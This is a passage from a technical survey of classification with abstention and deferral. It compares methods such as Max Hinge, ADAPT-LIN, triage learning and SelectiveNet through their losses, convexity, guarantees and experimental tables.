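The experiments are therefore important. Cortes and colleagues compared Max Hinge with the double hinge loss of Bartlett and Wegkamp, a convex method from 2008 that trains one function and abstains where |f(x)| is small. They used seven public data sets, five random splits of each, and the same choice of kernels for both methods. At c = 0.25 the averages were:

| Data set | Loss, double hinge with cutoff | Loss, Max Hinge | Rejected, double hinge with cutoff | Rejected, Max Hinge |
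|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5% | 43.9% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 5.5% | 70.0% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7% | 98.0% |

Max Hinge had the lower loss on six of the seven, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On skin, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. The exception was liver, where Max Hinge rejected 98% of the inputs. Its loss there, 0.248, is almost exactly what a model would get by rejecting everything, much as in the coin-flip example.

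Since the two methods rejected very different shares of inputs, Cortes and colleagues also moved the cutoff of the double hinge method until it rejected as much as Max Hinge did. In that comparison, Max Hinge has the lower error on all seven data sets, for example 9.2% against 18.6% on cod and 3.0% against 13.5% on skin. Both methods rejected 2.4% of inputs on cod, so a different choice of which inputs to reject could change the error by at most about 2.4 points. The rest of the 9.4-point gap must come from a better predictor. That may be a benefit of joint training, or the double hinge loss may produce a weaker classifier.

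The matched comparison is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the columns seem to use different denominators. The loss on skin adds up only if the 3.0% error is a share of all test inputs: 0.25 × 0.052 + 0.030 = 0.043. But the cutoff method's matched error on liver is 29.2%, which can't be a share of all inputs when the method answered only 2% of them. Max Hinge still leads on most data sets if its errors are divided by the share of inputs it answered. On pima, however, its error rises from 4.3% to about 14%, against 11.2% for the cutoff method, although the pima figures don't quite add up on either reading. The australian result is also odd. Raising the cutoff so that rejections went from 13.6% to 17.2% supposedly raised the error from 8.1% to 34.9%, but rejecting more inputs can't create new mistakes.

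### A cost, with no cap on rejections

All these models had the same rejection cost c, but their coverage ranged from 2% on liver to 97.6% on cod. Meeting a coverage budget would require trying a range of values for c and solving a new quadratic program for each, since c appears in the constraints and in β.

Cortes and colleagues call a limit on the share of rejected inputs a natural extension and say it will require new algorithms and generalisation bounds. Applying the same hinge to the limit would keep the problem convex, but the hinge overcounts abstentions. With β = 2, an input that the gate accepts with a score of 0.1 would count as 0.8 of an abstention, so the gate would have to accept many more inputs than the budget requires.

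Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, use surrogate losses to minimise abstention while capping the error rate within each of two classes. Their method learns one region for each class and abstains where the regions overlap. Separate caps suit a medical test, where missing a sick patient and alarming a healthy one are different mistakes. But coverage then results from training, as it does with a fixed abstention cost, and the guarantee for the surrogate version applies to a surrogate measure of abstention.

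### More than two classes

*Boosting with Abstention* uses exponential functions in place of the hinges of Plus Hinge. The loss is then calibrated if and only if the ratio of the gate's constant to the predictor's, β/α, equals 2√((1 − c)/c). This is about 3.46 at c = 0.25. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, tried to extend the result to K classes and found that the ratio had to satisfy two equations:

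β/α = 2√((1 − c)/c)

β/α = (K − 2) + 2√((K − 1)(1 − c)/c)

The two are the same with two classes, but with three classes and c = 0.25, the first requires 3.46 and the second about 5.90, so no choice of constants works.

The conflict arises because the exponential surrogate for the predictor's loss depends on how probability is spread among the classes other than the most probable one. Consider two inputs with class probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). Chow's rule uses only the top probability, so at c = 0.25 both inputs are exactly on the borderline. But the surrogate is larger on the second input, where the remaining probability is spread over two classes, and the gate responds to the surrogate. The first equation gives the right cutoff for inputs like the first, and the second equation gives it for inputs like the second. If one uses 3.46, the gate rejects inputs of the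 second type unless their top probability is at least about 0.92. With two classes the problem can't arise, because the top probability determines the other one.

Ni and colleagues proved that any smooth convex gate loss of this kind must depend only on the top probability at the borderline. They left open whether a suitable loss exists. In their experiments, jointly trained gates did badly. They got good results by training a predictor with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural network classifiers, and abstaining when its confidence fell below a cutoff.

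Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, found losses that work. They consider surrogates of the form

ℓ(f, x, y) · exp(αr(x)) + Ψ(c) · exp(−βr(x))

where ℓ is a loss for the predictor and Ψ is an increasing function. They show that the lowest expected value of ℓ on each input must be a fixed function of the top probability. Three known losses meet this condition:

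- **Mean absolute error** is 1 minus the softmax probability of the right class. Its expected value is lowest when the predictor puts all its probability on the most likely class, whatever the chances of the others.
- **The constrained hinge loss** adds up hinges over the wrong classes and requires the class scores to sum to zero.
- **The margin loss** depends on the gap between the right class's score and the best rival's, and is capped at 1.

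These were the first consistent losses for a separate multi-class gate, but Mao and colleagues say they may be hard to optimise. Networks train poorly on mean absolute error, the sum-to-zero constraint doesn't fit the usual softmax output, and the margin loss is not convex. The formula also multiplies the predictor's loss by a function of the gate, as before, so even the constrained hinge loss, which is convex by itself, becomes non-convex. The exponential loss would stay convex, but it fails the condition on the top probability.

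The guarantees are also numerically weak. For mean absolute error with n classes, a surrogate loss within ε of its minimum implies a true loss within 2n√ε of its minimum when ε is small. With ten classes, guaranteeing a true loss within 0.01 of its minimum would require an ε of 0.00000025.

When the available functions are restricted, the bounds contain an extra term, the minimizability gap. It is the lowest expected loss that one pair of functions can achieve across all inputs, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable on each input separately. In the coin-flip example, Max Hinge has a gap of 0.25, because one constant predictor achieves a loss of 0.625 at best, while choosing the best score for each kind of input would give 0.375. The gap is zero when all functions are available. Otherwise it can stay above zero no matter how much data there is, and a bound that includes it no longer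 guarantees the best available pair.

### One stage or two

Mao and colleagues also analyse two-stage training. The first stage trains the predictor on all inputs with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The second stage holds it fixed and chooses the gate's score r to minimise

1[f(x) ≠ y] · Φ(−r(x)) + c · Φ(r(x))

where Φ is a decreasing convex function such as exp(−t). The first factor is now a known 0 or 1, so the objective is convex in r. Unlike post-hoc thresholding, this trains a whole function for the gate, which can reject inputs on which the predictor is confident. Mao and colleagues prove that the two stages together are consistent, with no special condition on the predictor's loss.

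They compared both versions on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the average loss over three runs, including the penalty for abstaining. The last column shows the better of two earlier methods that treat abstention as an extra class.

| Data set | One stage, mean absolute error | Two stages | Better earlier method |
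|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.22% | 0.94% | 1.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.64% | 3.31% | 3.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.99% | 9.23% | 10.40% |

Two-stage training outperformed one-stage training in every comparison. Only the one-stage method had to use mean absolute error, so part of the gap may come from the choice of loss rather than the order of training. Mao and colleagues also left out softmax response because earlier work had found it inferior to the extra-class methods.

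Most later work replaces abstention with deferral to one or more fallback models. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single fallback and a constant cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the consistency results, including realizable consistency, to several fallbacks.

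*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) trains the fallbacks too. The system has T classifiers, each needing more computation than the last, and a router that picks one for each input. Liu and colleagues use a sum-to-zero hinge loss like the one above, weighted by the router's probability of choosing each classifier. The guarantee no longer has a square root, and the excess true loss is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss. With two classifiers and ten classes the factor is 18, so a surrogate loss within about 0.0006 of its minimum puts the true loss within 0.01 of its minimum. If the system tries the classifiers in sequence and decides after each whether to stop, the factor is 2^(T−1) · (K − 1), and Liu and colleagues prove that no smaller factor works in general.

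The router's weights still multiply the classifiers' losses, so this objective isn't convex either. Gradient descent still reached the best solution on synthetic data where that solution was known. In tests with language models, where the classifiers are small networks that read the models' answers, Liu and colleagues also report lower loss than both separately trained systems and earlier joint methods. The routers needed much more labelled data than the classifiers, so Liu and colleagues used the trained classifiers' predictions on 20,000 unlabelled inputs to correct the router. In one synthetic test, this changed 10.65% of routing decisions from wrong to right and 1.45% from right to wrong.

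*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the product by using one part of the model to estimate the class probabilities and another to estimate each fallback's chance of being right. The model defers when the best fallback's estimated chance exceeds the top class probability. The training loss is the sum of an ordinary loss for each part, so if the parts are separate networks, training them together has the same solutions as training them one after the other. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the two schedules differed by less than 0.001 in accuracy. Letting the parts share features raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%, while a loss from Mao's group with a separately trained gate reached about 91% at best. The small benefit of joint training here came from the shared features, since nothing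 in the loss encourages the predictor to neglect the inputs it will hand over.

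## Alternating minimisation with a penalty between two gates

Max Hinge is convex in the predictor and the gate together, but it can be far from the true loss. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Adaptive Classification for Prediction Under a Budget*, keep the product of gate and loss and use alternating minimisation. They add a second gate, used only during training, which makes each step convex.

### A cheap model in front of an expensive one

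The method starts from a fallback model f₀ that is accurate but resource-intensive, such as a large network on a server. Nan and Saligrama train f₀ first, without limiting the resources it uses, and then keep it fixed. They next train a predictor f and a gate g that both use few resources. The gate decides whether f or f₀ answers each input.

Their costs come mainly from features, the measurements that a model reads about each input. Each feature's cost counts once per input, even if both the gate and the predictor use it. The fallback f₀ usually needs all the features, so sending it an input incurs the full cost. When f answers instead, the cost includes only the features that f and g read.

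The ideal gate sends x to the fallback when

ℓ(f, x) − ℓ(f₀, x) > η · (cost of f₀ on x − cost of f on x)

The left side is the excess loss from using the cheap predictor, and the right side is the cost it would save. The constant η converts cost into loss, and its value depends on the budget. Chow's rule with an imperfect fallback makes the same comparison, with the penalty c on the right side. No real gate can apply the rule exactly, because both losses depend on the true label. Even estimating the fallback's loss on an input may require running the fallback, which the gate is meant to avoid.

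### The auxiliary gate

In the linear version, the deployed gate is

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v·x))

where v is a list of weights and g(x) is the probability of answering with f. The obvious objective is the average of g(x)·ℓ(f) + (1 − g(x))·ℓ(f₀). Even with f fixed, this is not convex in v, because the curve of g is S-shaped and bends both ways. Simple alternation between f and g would therefore have one easy step and one hard one.

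The auxiliary gate q avoids the hard step. It is a separate number qᵢ between 0 and 1 for each training input, with no formula connecting it to x. It takes the place of g in the objective, and a penalty keeps the two close:

minimise the average of qᵢ·ℓ(f) + (1 − qᵢ)·ℓ(f₀) + KL(qᵢ‖g(xᵢ)), plus γ times the feature cost

subject to the average of qᵢ being at least b

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two gates it is

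KL(q‖g) = q·log(q/g) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − g))

The penalty is zero when the gates agree. With q = 0.5, it is 0.51 if g = 0.9 and 1.61 if g = 0.99, so it is largest when g is nearly certain and q disagrees.

A NIPS 2017 reviewer of *Adaptive Classification for Prediction Under a Budget* asked why the method does not learn q directly and drop the other gate. In the published paper, Nan and Saligrama explain that giving q a formula with a finite number of parameters would generally make the problem non-convex again.

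### A bound on the system's log loss

The penalised objective is also an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. Suppose that the system uses f with probability g and f₀ otherwise. Let p and p₀ be the probabilities that f and f₀ give to the right label, so that ℓ(f) = −log p and ℓ(f₀) = −log p₀. The system as a whole gives the right label a probability of g·p + (1 − g)·p₀. For any q between 0 and 1, its log loss is

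−log(g·p + (1 − g)·p₀) = −log( q · (g·p/q) + (1 − q) · ((1 − g)·p₀/(1 − q)) )

The bracket on the right is now an average with weights q and 1 − q. Since −log is convex, its value at this average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), so the log loss is at most

−q·log(g·p/q) − (1 − q)·log((1 − g)·p₀/(1 − q)) = q·ℓ(f) + (1 − q)·ℓ(f₀) + KL(q‖g)

which is the objective without the feature cost.

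For example, let p = 0.6, p₀ = 0.9 and g = 0.5. The system gives the right label a probability of 0.75, for a log loss of 0.288. The bound is 0.308 with q = 0.5, and it equals the log loss with q = 0.4, which is f's share of that 0.75 (0.3 out of 0.75).

Without a budget, the best q always has this form and the bound is exact. The alternation is then expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with a hidden variable, which here is the choice between f and f₀. A budget can push q away from the value that makes the bound exact. Graça, Ganchev and Taskar show in *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints* that EM under such constraints minimises the original log loss plus the KL divergence between the unconstrained q and the nearest q that satisfies the constraints.

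### The two updates of ADAPT-LIN

The linear version of the method, ADAPT-LIN, alternates between updating q and updating f and g together. For the first update, each training input has two costs:

A = ℓ(f) − log g(x), for answering

B = ℓ(f₀) − log(1 − g(x)), for sending the input to the fallback

Each is a model's loss plus a charge for going against g. The update minimises the average of q·A + (1 − q)·B − H(q), where H(q) = −q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q) is the entropy of q. Entropy is highest at q = 0.5, so this term favours undecided values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of each input that q sends to the fallback:

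1 − q = 1 / (1 + exp(B − A + β))

β is the same for all inputs and discourages use of the fallback. It is zero if the solution already fits the budget. Otherwise it rises until the average of q equals b.

Suppose that three inputs have A − B equal to 2, 0 and −2, and that at most one third may go to the fallback. The charge that meets the budget is β ≈ 1.11:

| A − B | Share sent with β = 0 | Share sent with β = 1.11 | q |
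|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

An all-or-nothing gate would reject the first input and keep the other two. Here the first input still has a weight of 0.29 in the predictor's training, which reduces the risk of rejecting inputs before the predictor has learned them.

The second update holds q fixed and fits the predictor's weights w and the gate's weights v. With labels of +1 and −1 and N training inputs, it minimises

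(1/N) · Σ [ qᵢ·log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·(w·xᵢ))) − qᵢ·log g(xᵢ) − (1 − qᵢ)·log(1 − g(xᵢ)) ] + γ · Σ √(vⱼ² + wⱼ²)

The first term in the brackets is logistic regression for the predictor, with each input weighted by q. The other two terms are logistic regression for the gate, with q as the target. All three terms are convex.

The last sum has one term per feature j and stands in for the feature cost. The true cost depends on how many features have a non-zero weight in either model, and that count is not convex. The square-root term is convex and encourages the two models to share features. For example, weights of 3 and 4 on the same feature add 5 to the sum, while the same weights on different features add 7. The penalty is called group-sparse because it tends to set both weights of a feature to zero together. Without it, the two models could be fitted independently once q is fixed.

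### What convergence means

As with other alternating methods, the objective never rises. But q still multiplies the predictor's loss, so the problem as a whole is not convex and the objective may not reach its global minimum.

The objective is not jointly convex in q, g and p even when the probabilities themselves are treated as the variables, so the non-convexity is not just a result of using linear models. *Dynamic Model Selection for Prediction Under a Budget* (Nan and Saligrama, 2017), an earlier version of the work, states a lemma to the contrary. But if f₀ is always right and q, g and p all equal the same number t, the KL penalty is zero and the objective is −t·log t. Its values at t = 0.4 and t = 0.6 average 0.337, while its value at the midpoint is 0.347. A convex function's value at the midpoint cannot exceed that average.

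The starting point matters here, as it did in the six-input problem, and Graça and colleagues give the same warning about EM.

A synthetic example from Nan and Saligrama shows both what joint training can gain and how it depends on the start. It has four tight clusters of inputs:

| Cluster | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Inputs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | A |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 20 | B |
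| 3 | −1 | −1 | 15 | A |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 15 | B |

Each feature costs 1, and the fallback uses both and makes no errors. A linear predictor restricted to one feature gets 55 of the 70 inputs right with feature 1 and at most 50 with feature 2, so ordinary training chooses feature 1. If the gate also uses feature 1, it can keep only cluster 1 without errors, so the system answers 20 inputs using only feature 1.

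Feature 2 is worse on the whole data set but better for a system with a gate. It distinguishes clusters 3 and 4 from the rest and from each other, so the system can answer 30 inputs cheaply without errors. The average cost falls from 1.71 to 1.57. (Nan and Saligrama give 1.75 and 1.5, which would be right for clusters of equal size.)

ADAPT-LIN often but not always found feature 2 when it started from random weights near zero. On real data, Nan and Saligrama started the gate's weights at zero, so that g was one half everywhere, and started the predictor from a model fitted to all the data. This initialisation resembles Slow-Start, a remedy for gates that reject too much early in training.

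### The budget applies to q

The coverage constraint applies to q, but the deployed system uses g, so the budget carries over only to the extent that the two gates agree. They may disagree because q can treat each training input separately, while a linear g may be unable to match q on all of them.

The deployed system may miss the coverage budget even when q and g agree perfectly. If both are 0.4 on every input, q meets a budget of 40%, but a system that answers only when g exceeds one half would answer nothing. It would meet the budget only if it answered each input with probability g or used a different cutoff.

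Nan and Saligrama deal with this by trial and error. They train systems with many values of the budget and of γ, measure cost and accuracy on separate validation data, and keep the most accurate system that stays within the real budget. For one data set, they tried every combination of 30 values of γ, nine budgets and nine learning rates, 2,430 in total, with 20 rounds of alternation for each.

### Results with boosted trees

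A second version, ADAPT-GBRT, replaces the linear models with gradient-boosted trees. Boosting builds a model as a sum of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining error. The update of q stays the same. The other update adds a tree to the predictor, then a tree to the gate, and repeats. Each feature adds a penalty the first time a tree uses it, and both models can then use it without further penalty.

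Nan and Saligrama tested the method on five data sets. The table gives the reduction in average feature cost at an accuracy within 1% of the top:

| Data set | Task | Features | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | Distinguish two types of neutrino | 50 | 63% |
| Yahoo | Rank web pages for a search query | 519 | 58% |
| Forest | Identify forest cover from map data | 54 | 32% |
| Letters | Tell the first half of the alphabet from the second | 16 | 31% |
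| CIFAR-10 | Tell five image classes from the other five | 400 | 12% |

Only the Yahoo data set has real feature costs, which are measured in processor time and range from 1 to 200 units. On the other data sets, every feature has a cost of 1. One of the NIPS reviewers asked why the method gained so little on CIFAR-10 and which data sets would suit it. The published paper doesn't explain either.

ADAPT-GBRT did better overall than two earlier methods, GreedyMiser and BudgetPrune. GreedyMiser builds boosted trees with a penalty for using new features, and BudgetPrune trims a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. On Forest, GreedyMiser never exceeded 86% accuracy at any budget, while ADAPT-GBRT passed 90%. On Yahoo, BudgetPrune had higher precision than ADAPT-GBRT at budgets around 100, but lost accuracy sooner as the budget shrank.

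These comparisons provide little evidence about joint training, because neither competing method has a gate or a fallback. A system that can pass hard inputs to a strong model has an advantage regardless of how it is trained. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the fallback was 79.5% accurate, while the random forest that BudgetPrune started from was 69% accurate.

One baseline with the same structure as ADAPT-LIN selected features, trained the predictor, and then trained a gate on the predictor's mistakes. ADAPT-LIN did better on Letters and on the four clusters. But the baseline selected its features without regard to the gate, so its worse results may be due to the choice of features.

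The earlier version of the work has a more direct test, with no feature costs. The fallback was a model of 500 boosted trees, and the local device had room for only ten. Nan and Saligrama compared three ways to choose which inputs stay on the device. The first thresholds the ten-tree model's confidence. The others keep the same trees but fit new output values for a gate, either after training the predictor or jointly with it. The table gives the share of inputs that each system had to send away to reach a target accuracy:

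| Data set | Target accuracy | Confidence threshold | Gate trained afterwards | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 94.0% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| MiniBooNE | 93.8% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Forest | 88% | 43% | 42% | 43% |
| Forest | 87% | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 49% | 52% | 43% |

Joint training reduced the share of inputs sent by zero to six percentage points compared with a plain threshold. Random choice would have required sending 74% to 93% of inputs, so the threshold already provided most of the benefit. In later tests by Gangrade and colleagues, a threshold beat the alternating method in every comparison.

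The jointly trained system in the table replaced the KL penalty with the squared difference between the log-odds of q and g, where the log-odds of q is log(q/(1 − q)). Nan and Saligrama made this change because they found that KL can make the objective for the gate's weights almost flat, especially for linear gates, which slows training. With this penalty, fitting the gate becomes ordinary least squares, but the update of q is no longer convex and no longer has a closed form.

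### Alternating with a hard gate

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, use alternating minimisation with only one gate in the objective. When the gate abstains, a person handles the input, and a budget limits the share of inputs handled this way. They prove that for any fixed predictor, the best gate uses the predictor unless the predictor's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold t. The threshold is zero if that meets the budget, and otherwise just high enough to meet it.

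They also give a condition under which ordinary training is not good enough. At the best fit to all the data, the average gradient of the loss is zero. If the average gradient over the inputs that go to people is not zero, the average gradient over the answered inputs must point in the opposite direction. Training on the answered inputs alone can then fit them better.

Training repeats two steps:

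1. Rank the training inputs by the predictor's loss minus the person's loss, and keep the lowest share b. If the predictor beats the person on more inputs than that, keep all of those.
2. Improve the predictor by gradient descent on the kept inputs only.

The ranking depends on the true labels, which are unknown for new inputs. Okati and colleagues therefore fit a deployable gate to imitate the final ranking's decisions. They fit it only once, after the last round, so the predictor never adapts to this gate's limitations.

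In ADAPT-LIN, by contrast, the log g terms in A and B make q depend on what the deployed gate will do. Suppose the predictor's loss on an input is 1.5, the fallback's is 0, and the gate is 95% certain to answer because it can't distinguish this input from easy ones. With β = 0, the input gets a weight of q = 0.81 in the predictor's training, compared with 0.18 without the log g terms. The hard ranking would give it a weight of zero if the budget had room, although the deployed gate would probably still send it to the predictor.

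A small regression experiment shows how much the match between predictor and gate matters. Okati and colleagues generated 72 points from two S-shaped curves, each applying in different regions, and used a predictor that could represent only one such curve. People's answers were noisy, and the budget let them handle any number of inputs.

| Predictor | Gate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all inputs | None | 0.0053 |
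| Trained on all inputs | Best for this predictor | 0.0020 |
| Trained by alternation | Best for this predictor | 0.0009 |
| Trained by alternation | Best for the other predictor | 0.0031 |

With ideal gates, which use the true answers, alternation more than halved the loss compared with adding a gate afterwards. But the specialised predictor with the wrong gate did worse than the ordinary predictor with its own gate.

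On real data, Okati and colleagues trained neural networks to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 10,000 galaxy images by shape. Their method had a lower test error on both than four other methods, including a softmax-response threshold. It did best when people could handle up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies, which are low-coverage settings. The true label was the majority vote of the same people who served as the fallback, which makes the fallback look more accurate than it might against independent labels.

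### What the triage guarantee is worth

Okati and colleagues prove that each round lowers the loss if the learning rate is small enough, because choosing a new best gate can't raise the loss and the gradient step lowers it. The proof uses exact gradients, but the actual algorithm estimates them from small batches and ranks the inputs within each batch.

They also describe a second result as a global convergence guarantee for convex losses. Let H be the steepest slope of the loss, and let λ and Λ be its lowest and highest curvature. In the limit, the gap between the alternation's loss and the best possible loss is at most

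4H²Λ / (λ²b²)

This number doesn't shrink with more rounds or more data. It is also too large to say anything about the algorithm. With the best gate fixed, the objective has a curvature of at least λb and a slope of at most H. No parameters can therefore be further than 2H/(λb) from the best ones, and their loss can exceed the best by at most H times that distance:

2H² / (λb)

This smaller bound holds for any parameters, including untrained ones, and the theorem's bound is always at least twice as large. In the six-input problem, where the same alternation gets stuck, the theorem's bound on the gap is about 63, even though the squared error there is at most 1.96 for any prediction within the range of the labels.

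The hard-gate alternation can also fail when a perfect solution exists. *Who Should Predict?* tested it and other earlier methods on synthetic data for which some linear predictor and linear gate make no errors, and none found a good pair.

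## SelectiveNet: gradient descent on the non-convex loss

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, updates the predictor and the gate together at every step, whereas the alternating methods hold one fixed while improving the other. It is a single neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent on the product of gate and loss. It doesn't replace this product with a convex bound, and training is not guaranteed to find the best solution. But neural networks have non-convex losses even without a gate, and gradient descent usually trains them well.

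Geifman and El-Yaniv explain the idea with an exam that has ten questions, one per topic, and lets students answer any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten, so Alice should get the higher grade. Alice represents joint training, and Bob represents a predictor trained on all inputs with a threshold added afterwards. But Alice has to pick her five topics before she knows much about any of them, and the same problem is the main difficulty in training SelectiveNet.

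### One body and three heads

The first part of the network is a shared body, a stack of layers that turns each input into a list of features. Three smaller parts, called heads, read these features:

- The prediction head f gives the answer.
- The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the gate.
- The auxiliary head h does the same task as f, but only during training.

In the image experiments, the body was VGG-16, a standard image network, adapted to produce 512 features. The prediction and auxiliary heads each had a single softmax layer. The selection head had a hidden layer of 512 units and one output, a raw score z, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts to the gate value g. After training, the auxiliary head is discarded, and the model answers when g exceeds 0.5. One pass through the network gives both the answer and the gate value, whereas MC-dropout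 took 100 passes per image in these experiments.

### The loss

Take m training inputs with losses ℓᵢ and gate values gᵢ. Their coverage is φ = (1/m) · Σ gᵢ, and their selective risk is R = Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ. With b as the target coverage (the paper writes it as c), SelectiveNet minimises

½ · [ R + λ · max(0, b − φ)² ] + ½ · (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The bracket contains the selective risk and a penalty for too little coverage. The last term is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss, which weights every input equally. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32 and used the half-and-half weighting in all their experiments without tuning it.

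With a target coverage of 0.8, a batch with coverage 0.7 incurs a penalty of 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. At coverage 0.78 the penalty is 0.013, and at 0.8 or above it is zero.

SelectiveNet enforces the coverage budget with a quadratic penalty, which is zero when coverage meets the budget and finite when it doesn't, so training can break the budget. Geifman and El-Yaniv call this a variant of the interior point method, but an interior point method keeps every trial solution within the constraint by adding a barrier, such as −log(φ − b), that rises to infinity as coverage falls towards the budget.

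### Which gates rise and which fall

The derivative of the loss with respect to one gate value shows how training moves that gate. By the quotient rule,

∂R/∂gᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σ gⱼ − Σ gⱼℓⱼ / (Σ gⱼ)² = (ℓᵢ − R) / (m·φ)

Because gradient descent moves against the derivative, when coverage is above the budget it raises the gate for inputs whose loss is below the current selective risk and lowers it for inputs whose loss is above. The selective risk is an average of the accepted inputs' losses, so some of these inputs have losses above it unless all the losses are equal. Gradient descent keeps lowering the gate for those inputs until coverage reaches the budget.

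Below the budget, the penalty adds −(2λ/m) · (b − φ) to the derivative. The gate then rises whenever

ℓᵢ < R + 2λφ · (b − φ)

Suppose a batch has five inputs and the target coverage is 0.8. The table gives m times the derivative for each gate in two situations. A negative number means gradient descent raises the gate.

| Loss | All gates at 0.9 (coverage 0.9) | Last gate at 0.3 (coverage 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
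| 0.1 | −1.00 | −2.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −1.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.56 | −1.53 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.76 |
| 3.0 | 2.22 | 1.68 |

With all gates at 0.9, the selective risk is 1.0, so the gates of the last two inputs fall. When the last gate reaches 0.3, coverage is slightly below the budget and the cutoff is 0.69 + 1.00 = 1.69. The fourth gate then rises again, and only the gate of the last and hardest input keeps falling towards rejection.

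A fixed λ also leaves coverage slightly below the budget. At coverage 0.78, an input whose loss is 1.0 above the selective risk has a derivative of almost zero. If that is the next input the gate would have to accept, training stops there, two percentage points below the budget. A larger λ would narrow the gap.

### How training can lock in the wrong inputs

In the predictor's gradient, input i has weight gᵢ / Σ gⱼ, so the predictor learns less from input i when gᵢ falls relative to the other gate values. This can start the feedback described earlier, in which the gate rejects inputs before the predictor has learned them.

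This feedback is harmless if the rejected inputs are the ones that will still be hard at the end of training, but early losses predict that poorly. With ten classes, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on every image. Suppose that after a few steps the loss is 2.2 on half the images and 2.4 on the other half, only because of the random starting weights. The selective risk is 2.3, so the first group's gates rise and the second group's fall. Once the gates reach 0.9 and 0.3, the first group has three times as much weight in the predictor's training. The penalty doesn't correct this, because it depends only on how many inputs the gate accepts.

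The sigmoid makes the gate's choice harder to reverse. A small change in the raw score z changes the gate g by g(1 − g) times as much, a factor of 0.25 when g is 0.5 but about 0.01 when g is 0.01. A gate near zero therefore recovers slowly, even after the loss on its input has dropped.

The auxiliary head is meant to prevent this. Geifman and El-Yaniv write that without it, the network would focus on a fraction of the training set before learning accurate low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong subset. Because the auxiliary loss weights every input equally, the shared body keeps learning from rejected inputs. Slow-Start has a similar purpose, but it trains the predictor alone only at first, while the auxiliary head is used throughout training.

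The auxiliary loss also limits how far the network can specialise. At 70% coverage with gates at 0 and 1, an accepted input has a weight of 1/0.7 in the selective loss and 1 in the auxiliary loss, which add up to 1.21 after halving each. A rejected input counts only in the auxiliary loss, so its weight is 0.5. If the two heads have similar gradients, the body therefore still learns about 40% as much from a rejected input as from an accepted one. At 50% coverage, as in the exam example, the figure is a third, so Alice still studies the hard topics, but less than the easy ones.

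The protection is also incomplete, because the auxiliary head h trains the body but not the prediction head f. If the gate rejects a whole class of images, h may learn to recognise them from the shared features while f does not, and the gate responds only to the loss of f.

Geifman and El-Yaniv report that giving the selective loss very little weight leads to poor selective risk, but they give no results for a network without the auxiliary head. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) removed the auxiliary heads from a version of SelectiveNet that also outputs intervals. At a target of 50% coverage, this raised the error on 14 of 18 data sets. The median change was 2%, but individual results ranged from 37% lower error to 41% higher.

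### Low budgets weaken the penalty

*SelectiveNet*'s image experiments go no lower than 70% coverage. At much lower targets, the same λ of 32 does far less to enforce the budget. The penalty for zero coverage is 20.5 when the target is 80%, but only 0.32 when it is 10%. Multiplying every gate value by the same factor leaves selective risk unchanged, so selective risk does not discourage tiny gate values either.

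The rule for rising gates gives a more exact account. Below the budget, the penalty raises the cutoff by 2λφ(b − φ). This is largest when coverage is half the target, where it equals λb²/2:

| Target coverage | Penalty at zero coverage | Largest rise in the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.48 | 10.24 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 |

A loss of 10.24 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 0.00004, so at a target of 80% the penalty can raise almost any gate if coverage falls far enough. At a target of 10%, it can never raise the gate of an input whose loss is more than 0.16 above the selective risk. Losses differ by much more than that early in training, so only a few gates can rise. If coverage drops below half the target, the penalty raises the cutoff less and less. The predictor may then learn from a handful of images while most gates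 are too close to zero to recover.

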